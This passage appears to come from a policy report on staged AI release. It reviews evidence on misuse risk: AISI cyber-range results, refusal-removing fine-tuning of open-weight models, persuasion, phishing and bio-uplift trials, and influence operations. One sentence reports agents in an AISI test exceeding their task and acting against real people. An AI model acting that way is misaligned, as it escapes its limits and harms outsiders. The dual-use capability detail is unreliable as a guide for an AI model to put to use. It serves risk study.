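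With only ten attempts, all three successes would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten even if both models had the same chance of finishing. Later results make luck an unlikely explanation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 attempts in 10. It also finished 3 in 10 on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones 3 times in 10, and AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

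The newer checkpoint complicates staged release because, as AISI points out, a large gain in capability doesn't always require a new model release. If a developer publishes one checkpoint, watches for misuse and then publishes an "update", the update may be capable enough to count as a new stage.

The models performed similarly on short tasks and differed mainly on tasks that required many steps in a row. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, Mythos Preview solved more than 85 per cent of one of AISI's easier sets of capture-the-flag challenges, about as many as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

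Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, describes the same weakness in *CyScenarioBench*. Models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. For the model under test, they seem more likely to overestimate it, because they make the model look more capable of a whole attack than it is. But they could badly underestimate the risk from the next model if its main improvement is in joining tasks together.

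### Cyber trends and general trends

AISI also estimates the length of security task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the estimate was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would make tasks 2.8 times as long in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would make them 5.9 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A developer that had planned its next release around the November estimate would have underestimated the pace within half a year.

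AISI can't yet tell whether the two models mark a faster trend or a single jump, partly because its test has become too easy for them. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The speed-up before Mythos Preview is better established. AISI recalculated the 4.7-month figure, leaving out a different model each time, and every result was between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

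Growth in general capability didn't speed up in the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, was 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since 2024.

General capability can rise steadily while performance on one task rises suddenly, as Ruan and colleagues' curves for three-digit subtraction showed. The index would be a useful warning if a developer knew the score at which a model could complete a particular attack, but the developer would have to find that score by testing models on the attack.

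OpenAI's risk ratings for its models rose faster than the index would suggest. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical level above it. In August 2025 OpenAI judged that every model it had evaluated was below High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical.

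There are only two of these levels, and they are judgements, so a model that has improved only slightly can still move up a level. But a change in level affects what OpenAI will release and to whom. Anyone who planned for Astra using the index alone would have expected an ordinary year's progress.

### From no successes to every attempt

After April, AISI built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, including automated protection on individual machines, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI told the models to obtain an administrator's credential in the research part of the network and gave them no hints.

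GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to the end, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. The change is much sharper than on The Last Ones, and chance can't plausibly explain it.

The attacks were also cheap. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Speed and cost therefore kept improving even after success rates had reached 100 per cent, which would matter to an attacker with many targets.

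In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. AISI was more careful, saying it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its test range had no defences. Readers could easily conclude that the model lacked a capability that nobody had tested.

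The Zero Energy cybersecurity test took five months to design and build, and OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them. AISI could test the leading models directly and count their partial successes, which gave it much more evidence than a developer relying on public reports of misuse would have had.

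GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, although other tests had shown that it had considerable relevant skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes several zero-days, or previously unknown security flaws, that the model found in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model found and exploited others that Sol had missed, and that its successful attempts cost substantially less.

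Scores on tests of building exploits have also risen quickly. OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4. Both figures are the developers' own. A perfect score leaves no room to measure improvement in later models.

### Slower change in biology

Tests of chemical and biological knowledge show a less dramatic pattern. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months. Hazardous knowledge, measured with multiple-choice questions, rose in every family. When models complied with requests for dangerous content, an AI judge rated how usable their answers were. Those ratings differed by only 8.6 points between models and did not fall over time.

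The flat ratings are weak evidence that newer models are no more dangerous. The judge's ranking agreed only moderately with the ranking by three human experts, so the judge could have missed a modest increase. Newer models may also refuse the worst requests more often, which would leave only milder answers to rate. Someone who removed the refusals might find a larger difference.

Biology scores also rose fairly smoothly with size in Dombrowski and colleagues' Llama 3 models once their safeguards were removed. The contrast with cybersecurity comes partly from the scoring, because an exam gives credit for each question, while an attack on Zero Energy counts only if the model reaches the credential. A smooth rise in knowledge therefore doesn't show that usefulness to an attacker rises smoothly too. If somebody could safely test models on a whole biological project, success might rise as suddenly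 as it did in cybersecurity.

### Testing the unreleased model

A developer that has already trained its next model can make the changes an attacker would make and then test the model privately. The developer then doesn't have to infer the model's capability from its size. If the tests resemble real attacks, the developer can also judge with less uncertainty how useful the model would be to an attacker.

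Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in 2025, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this attacker as having technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals nearly to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the trained models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High capability in both fields, and with other developers' open-weight models.

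The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Training hardly improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints on any of the five simulated networks, which Wallace and colleagues rated easy or medium.

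Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. A later model could therefore be much better at attacks just because it is better at long tasks in general, even if its developer never trained it on security. Tests of security knowledge alone would give little warning of this improvement.

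Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching publicly available code for flaws on their own machine. On a live network they would probably alert the defenders, so the model could be nearly useless there.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. In deciding to publish the weights, OpenAI also considered that other open-weight models already did about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

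They did warn against relying only on what each release adds, since a series of small additions could eventually reach High or Critical. OpenAI's reasoning about the last GPT-2 release had the same weakness. Testing each model against a fixed level of danger avoids this problem, provided the developer doesn't raise that level whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

Developers of open-weight models can also learn from tests of other companies' hosted models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A developer whose next open-weight model resembles Astra can use AISI's results for Astra without first releasing a weaker model. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach Astra's standard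 during 2027.

### When testers get too little out of a model

A private test can be falsely reassuring if the testers don't try hard enough. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on the tasks it uses to estimate its doubling times, to compare old and new models. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. A tester with a small token budget could have concluded that the model couldn't do the sixth task.

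Tests that give models the same small token budget can also understate progress between generations. AISI found that newer models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so the gap between two models may be larger for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

Wallace and colleagues tried harder than most testers but acknowledged that they may still have underestimated gpt-oss. They gave it fairly simple tools, and their training examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also tried three other ways to improve its performance on cybersecurity tasks, and none added more than four percentage points. This is some evidence that the model was near its limit in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what people could do with the same weights and better tools a year later.

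AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, larger budgets or a human partner might have helped the models. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary customers could do. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so a hosted model can be harder to misuse than its weaker predecessor. The results without safeguards are the better guide to how a model with public weights could be misused.

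### A test range and a real target

A range can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to notice the attack and respond. AISI turned off some of Windows's built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Real company networks are usually larger, and most depend on cloud services, which the range lacked.

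The lack of a security team on the test range may matter most. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack in 60 per cent of attempts with no security team present. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of alerting a security team, and an alert always stops the attack, about 43 per cent of attempts would succeed. At 5 per cent per step, only about 12 per cent would. Two models with the same score on an undefended range could therefore have very different success rates against a defended company, depending on how often they trigger alerts.

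Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that realistic tests now probably need active defenders, because models have become too capable for simpler tests. Tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A developer would find it hard to repeat the same test on each new model, since a different team of defenders could change the score even if the model had not improved.

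The NCSC is sensibly cautious about the Zero Energy results. Haigh said they don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. Many real networks are less secure than the test range, so an attacker who will accept any victim may need less capability than the test required.

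Making tests more realistic can also make them dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task in a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening its controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access, which was safer but denied the models a tool that any attacker could give them.

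## Experiments with people across model sizes and generations

AISI could measure how well a model attacks a computer network by having it attack one. Measuring misuse that works by deceiving, persuading or teaching people requires experiments with people, which are slower and more expensive. Few of these experiments compare many models. Those that do show smooth improvement on some measures, almost no improvement on others, and occasionally a sudden jump.

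### Telling machine-written news from human news

In 2020 OpenAI tested whether readers could recognise news written by eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model wrote articles of about 200 words for 25 real headlines. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mix of its articles and real ones, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each. A reader who guessed at random would be right half the time.

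Readers were right 76 per cent of the time for the smallest model and between 61 and 68 per cent of the time for the next four sizes, with no clear trend. They were right 60 per cent of the time for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 55 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52 per cent for the largest, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Longer articles of about 500 words didn't help readers, who were again right 52 per cent of the time for the largest model.

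Readers' accuracy fell quickly at first, then flattened as it approached 50 per cent. It fell by only 3 points between the two largest models, although the larger one was far better at arithmetic. A developer who relied on the reader test alone would have thought that little had changed between those two models.

The larger model offered little more to a propagandist who only needs text that passes for human, because the 13-billion-parameter model was already nearly good enough. Readers in the Cornell study had similarly found the two largest GPT-2 models about equally credible. But once readers are guessing whether a person wrote an article, the test can show almost no further improvement. It also didn't measure whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

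### Persuasion by a single message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, directly measured changes in people's opinions. They collected 720 messages from 24 models. Each message was roughly 150 to 250 words long and argued for a position on one of ten American political issues. Nearly 26,000 American adults read a model's message, a message by a human researcher or nothing, and then said how far they agreed with a position. The researchers gave all the open-weight models the same fine-tuning so that differences in later training would not obscure the effect of size.

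A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, so a doubling added about 0.9. More complicated curves did not fit significantly better.

They concluded that the leading models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. That is stronger than their fitted line suggests, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. But their direct comparisons support it better. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models at the time, did significantly better than a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion parameters, although the line implies a gap of nearly 5 points if the leading models had 300 billion. (Their developers have not disclosed their sizes, and the researchers used 300 billion as a cautious guess.)

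The researchers also scored each model out of 3 for whether it wrote coherently, kept to the topic and argued for the side it had been given. They estimated that models scoring 2 or less didn't persuade anyone, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After they adjusted for this score, size no longer had a significant effect on persuasiveness. The leading models already had full marks, so the researchers expected larger models to be little more persuasive.

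The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that a trend that looks smooth across 24 models can contain a step and a plateau. A developer whose first stage scored 2 might see no successful propaganda and be surprised by the next model, while one whose first stage scored 3 could expect the next model's messages to be only slightly more persuasive. Neither could tell from size alone which situation it was in, because the models also differed in training data and design.

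### Persuasion in conversation

Writing a single message uses little of what a chatbot can do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written.

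Persuasiveness rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The rise was 1.8 points among open-weight models that the researchers had given the same later training. It was only 0.3 points among models that companies had trained in their own ways, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so the researchers found no reliable effect of scale in that group.

Later training could matter more than a large increase in scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. A hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points, according to the fitted trend. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had both probably used far more training compute.

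The researchers also made a small open-weight model more persuasive without making it larger. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. Llama 3.1-8B then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Few outsiders could collect that many conversations, but anyone who had such a reward model could use it with any model whose weights were public.

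These results make the record of an early release stage less informative about persuasion. The effect of size is smooth and modest, which helps forecasting. But if a developer changed its later training between two releases, persuasiveness could jump by more than size would predict, and an outsider could produce a similar jump in the model already published.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a preprint first posted in June 2026) compared leading models with skilled people. These included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, the AI had more than three times the effect of professional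 fundraisers.

The models' advantage seems to have come from speed. Debaters wrote 54-word replies in about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had been coached using the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

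A small model can also write quickly and make things up. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's 9 points in the 2025 study slightly exceed the debaters' 8.3, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and issues. The 2026 study tested six leading models and no small ones, so it can't show how large a model has to be to beat an expert.

A propagandist doesn't need a model that beats experts. The researchers paid the fundraisers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, so a much less persuasive model could be the better choice if its conversations cost a few pence. Even if persuasiveness grows smoothly, use could rise suddenly once models are persuasive enough to make the cheaper conversations worthwhile.

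When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that wanted lasting change would probably have to repeat its conversations, which favours whoever can hold them most cheaply.

### Phishing with and without a human editor

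In phishing, the clearest change between model generations was that newer models no longer needed a human editor. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers, most of them from universities, into four groups. The volunteers expected marketing emails and didn't know the researchers would record whether they clicked a link.

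| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI emails from profiles that another program had compiled from web searches. Several studies the year before had found that AI models needed human help to match experts. In this experiment, human help raised the click rate by 2 percentage points, which is less than one extra click in a group of 25.

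If the change is real, the 2023 models needed a human editor to match experts, while the 2024 model could match them alone. This kind of step matters most for targeted phishing because it can cut the labour cost of a targeted email to nearly zero, even without a jump in average quality. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences.

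However, the evidence for the step is weak. With about 25 people in a group, the true click rate for AI emails could be from about 35 to 71 per cent. The AI emails also contained much more personal detail than the expert email, which was the same for everyone in its group. If that detail explains most of their success, the trial measured the search program as much as the writing. The earlier studies used different people, emails and tools, and nobody has tested successive models in the same trial.

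Two later studies suggest how much personalisation may matter in phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails. Seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, by contrast, giving models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point to their persuasiveness. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compares emails with four levels of workplace information, but its participants knew the messages were simulated phishing, and the researchers say they did not design the study to estimate how often such emails would succeed. Neither phishing study compares generations of models.

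### A null result in the laboratory

In biology, researchers have run one fairly large randomised trial in a real laboratory, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Its 153 participants were all novices. Some had access to AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. The tasks were stand-ins for harmful work. The core sequence of tasks was too hard for nearly everyone. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with five people without (6.6 per cent).

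There were too few successes to tell whether the models helped. A standard calculation puts the ratio of the two groups' success rates between about 0.2 and 2.8, so the models could have made success nearly three times as likely, or far less likely.

The separate tasks gave a little more information. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarise the trial as having found no significant effect on its main measure and a modest benefit at intermediate steps. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

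Modest help at each step can have almost no visible effect on how often people complete a whole sequence until a better model increases that help. The table shows two invented sequences of five independent steps. Without a model, novices complete each sequence 6.6 per cent of the time.

| Sequence | Without a model | With a slightly helpful model | With a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps equally hard | 6.6% (58% per step) | 9.2% (62% per step) | 33% (80% per step) |
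| One hard step | 6.6% (four steps at 90%, one at 10%) | 8.9% (four at 97%, one at 10%) | 44% (four at 97%, one at 50%) |

In a group of 77 people, the slightly helpful model would produce about two extra successes, too few for a trial of this size to distinguish from luck. The better model would produce 20 or more. A null result for the first model therefore cannot be used to predict the effect of the second, even though the improvement on each step (first row) is not especially large.

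If every step in the real sequence had been like those in the first row, and AI had made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each one, about 27 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The null result therefore means that either the true benefit was smaller than 1.4 or AI didn't help with the hardest steps. If it didn't help with those, a developer would want to know whether the next model does. For physical work, that may depend on whether the model can correct someone's technique, which a written exam doesn't test.

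AI models already seem to help novices much more with written work than with physical work. Gupta and colleagues list a trial by Arora and colleagues in which 57 novices did biology tasks on computers and were about four times as accurate with AI models, including several from 2025. Models of about the same generation had no detectable effect on whether novices could finish laboratory work. A developer who had only the computer-based result would have overestimated how much the models helped in practice, but might have thought they were a long way from helping if it had only the laboratory result.

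### How many people a trial needs

When few people succeed at a task, a trial must be very large to detect an effect. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each of two groups, using the usual 5 per cent significance level. Power is the chance that the trial would detect the effect if it were real.

| Success rate without the model | Effect of the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
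|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | five times as likely | 35 | 56 |
| 6.6% | twice as likely | 320 | 530 |
| 1% | five times as likely | 285 | 470 |
| 1% | twice as likely | 2,300 | 3,800 |

A trial with 153 participants was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold effect but much too small to detect a doubling. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least 95 per cent power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. They argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. A developer that releases models in stages should probably aim to detect effects smaller than fivefold, because if each stage doubled a novice's chance of success, trials designed to find fivefold effects could miss every increase.

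Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers who find no significant effect test whether any effect is small enough to be harmless before claiming safety. Hong and colleagues' main result would fail such a test with a doubling as the threshold, because a doubling is well within the range consistent with their data.

Trials can use fewer people if they measure partial progress, because every participant then provides information. But as with AISI's 32 steps, the average can hide a single step that stops everyone.

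### Laboratories' own comparisons

Few trials have tested more than one generation of models on the same task. Anthropic has run several, and Vaccaro and colleagues collected the results as uplift ratios. An uplift ratio is the average score of people with the model divided by the average score of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model didn't help.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
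|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a biological weapon, first trial | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| Planning to acquire a biological weapon, later trial | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | – |
| Reconstructing a virus | 1.3 | – | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Within each trial the newer or larger model did better, but no trial showed a jump like the one on AISI's hardest range, from no successes to success on every attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio on the planning task was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the other. That gap is larger than the one between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 on the virus task, so comparing a new model's ratio with one from an old trial could easily mislead.

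The later planning trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group, according to Gupta and colleagues. If the score of the group without AI were 20 per cent too high or too low by chance, a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.7 or 2.5. This error would shift the ratios of all models that share a comparison group in the same direction, so the models' order is more reliable than their exact ratios.

Ratios can also flatten because the task has become too easy, even if models are still improving. If people without AI score 40 out of 100, no model can have a ratio above 2.5, so ratios near that limit may look like slowing progress. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible.

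Earlier trials by other organisations found smaller effects. An OpenAI trial with 100 participants found a ratio of 1.15 for GPT-4. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a trial in which 15 teams planned attacks, and found a ratio of 0.94 for models from 2023. Neither result was statistically significant. With Anthropic's figures, these results suggest that models began to help noticeably sometime between 2023 and 2025. But the tasks, scoring and participants also differed between trials, so nobody can reliably infer a trend from them.

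### Estimating uplift from benchmark scores

Large trials take months, and developers release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using old trials to estimate the uplift from new models. Researchers would fit a regression of the form

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is the uplift ratio for one kind of harm, each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β measures how much the ratio changes when that score rises by one point. The developer of a new model would put its benchmark scores into the formula. It would run a new trial only as an occasional check, or if the estimate exceeded a limit it had set beforehand. Each kind of harm would have its own benchmarks, such as graduate-level biology for biological misuse and writing exploits for cybersecurity.

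This resembles the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, with experiments on people in place of a hard benchmark. But Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models. The table of trials that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled contains nine uplift ratios across four tasks, with at most four ratios per task. A regression with three benchmarks as predictors would generally fit three ratios perfectly, even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift.

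Using a straight line is another problem. In the invented sequences above, the slightly helpful model has a ratio of about 1.4 and the better one a ratio of 5 or more. A line through earlier models with ratios near 1 would predict another ratio near 1. Fitting a separate regression to each step might work better, since success on each step changes more gradually. Testing small, old models alongside new ones in the same trial would also help, because it would give the regression a range of abilities. This would require little extra design work but more participants.

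For now, the proposal is most useful for deciding which models to test with people first. If a new model scores well above every model in earlier trials on the relevant benchmarks, the results of those trials shouldn't reassure anyone, whatever the formula predicts.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Researchers who decide what counts as a small effect after seeing the results can find a reason to call theirs small. OpenAI used one comparison for GPT-2 in August 2019 and a more favourable one in November. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, propose that researchers fix "Threshold Exceedance Criteria" before the trial. The criteria specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the trial covers and how large an improvement counts as "material".

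The researchers tested the method on an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote attack plans in the four CBRN fields. In each field, one group planned with only public tools, a second used the model from the start, and a third planned without it and revised the plan with it the next day. Experts then scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which had involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

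Only the radiological plans met the standard for uplift, even though experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in nearly the same share of chemical plans (69 per cent) as radiological ones (68 per cent). This is also a reason for caution about the regression, because a benchmark that measured only the quality of a model's answers would have predicted about the same uplift in both fields.

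After changing the model's training and content filters, Amazon repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the criteria. That is reassuring for a hosted model, but for one with public weights the earlier result would be more relevant, because outsiders could undo the changes.

The method strictly corrects for testing many measures at once, which reduces false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to report the uncorrected results too. This is also useful in staged release, because a yes-or-no verdict treats a model just below the limit like one far below it. Researchers need the underlying scores to judge how close the next model might come to the limit.

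Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' scores are forecasts. Gupta and colleagues expect researchers to have to recalibrate the limits as models improve. This may be necessary if the old tests become too easy, but a developer that adjusts the limits after each generation could lose the advantage of fixed limits.

### The lag behind the newest models

Hong and colleagues' trial came out more than half a year after the release of the models it tested. By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model. A developer deciding whether to release a model like Astra would learn little from the trial's null result. If a developer left three months between stages, it would usually release the next model before a trial of the last one was finished.

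The lag matters less for developers of open-weight models that trail the leaders. If open-weight models were as far behind in biology as AISI found them to be on cyber tasks in 2025, the leading models tested in a mid-2025 trial would have been less capable than the leading models of February 2026 but about as capable as that month's open-weight models. Developers of those open-weight models could rely on the trial only if the participants had used versions that didn't refuse to help.

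## Misuse observed after release

Most of the evidence on whether criminals, spies and propagandists misuse AI models, and whether anyone notices when they do, comes from AI companies, which publish reports on some of the accounts they have closed. Charities and police forces supply the rest. Experiments can't answer these questions because they only show what people can do with a model when a researcher asks them to try.

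### Propaganda in bulk

OpenAI made the largest GPT-2 available for anyone to download in November 2019. While monitoring for misuse that year, it found people discussing misuse but nobody acting on it. The well-documented cases of propaganda written by language models came about four years later. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly.org, a site in a Russian-backed propaganda network. A team led by Morgan Wack of Clemson examined nearly 23,000 of its articles. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the site doubled its output after its operators adopted AI tools, and the articles remained as persuasive as before. Doppelganger, a larger Russian operation, was experimenting with AI at about the same time. CyberScoop reported that Meta found real users hardly spread articles from Doppelganger's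 fake news outlets.

A rough calculation from the Cornell experiments suggests that a propagandist willing to check drafts could have saved time with GPT-2 in May 2019. If so, visible misuse came more than four years after the model became useful. Models improved greatly in that time, but they also became much easier to use. Running GPT-2 took some technical skill, while ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, needs only a web browser. The dates don't show whether poor quality or inconvenience had deterred propagandists. A developer that monitored GPT-2 for two years and saw no misuse would have learned little about the misuse that appeared in 2023.

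Companies use the Breakout Scale to rate how far such campaigns spread. It runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6. The ratings up to June 2026 in the table are OpenAI's. The earliest comes from its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, and the next three come from its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The last two ratings come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

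| Reported | Operation | Rating | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five separate operations | 2 at most | Several platforms, no real audience |
| February 2026 | Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Low 4 | Regional news sites |
| February 2026 | Pro-Russian articles for African readers | Low 4 | African news sites |
| February 2026 | Posts linked to the Russian network Rybar | High 3 | Many accounts on X and Telegram |
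| June 2026 | China-linked "Tech and Tariffs" accounts | 1 | One platform |
| September 2026 | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 2 | Its own sites and accounts |
| September 2026 | Russian-run content for a radio station in the Central African Republic | 4 | Daily broadcasts, Telegram and local news |

The highest ratings rose after 2024, but better writing probably wasn't the reason. The Argentine operation's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. It got a 4 because some regional news outlets published its articles, and OpenAI could not establish how that happened. The radio station already had listeners, and Russia's Wagner Group had funded it since 2017.

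One of the Rybar operators generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most-read tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-read had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the text. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, had made a similar point in 2024. He said in an NPR story carried by WFDD that the operations were "still struggling with the old problem" of getting people to believe them.

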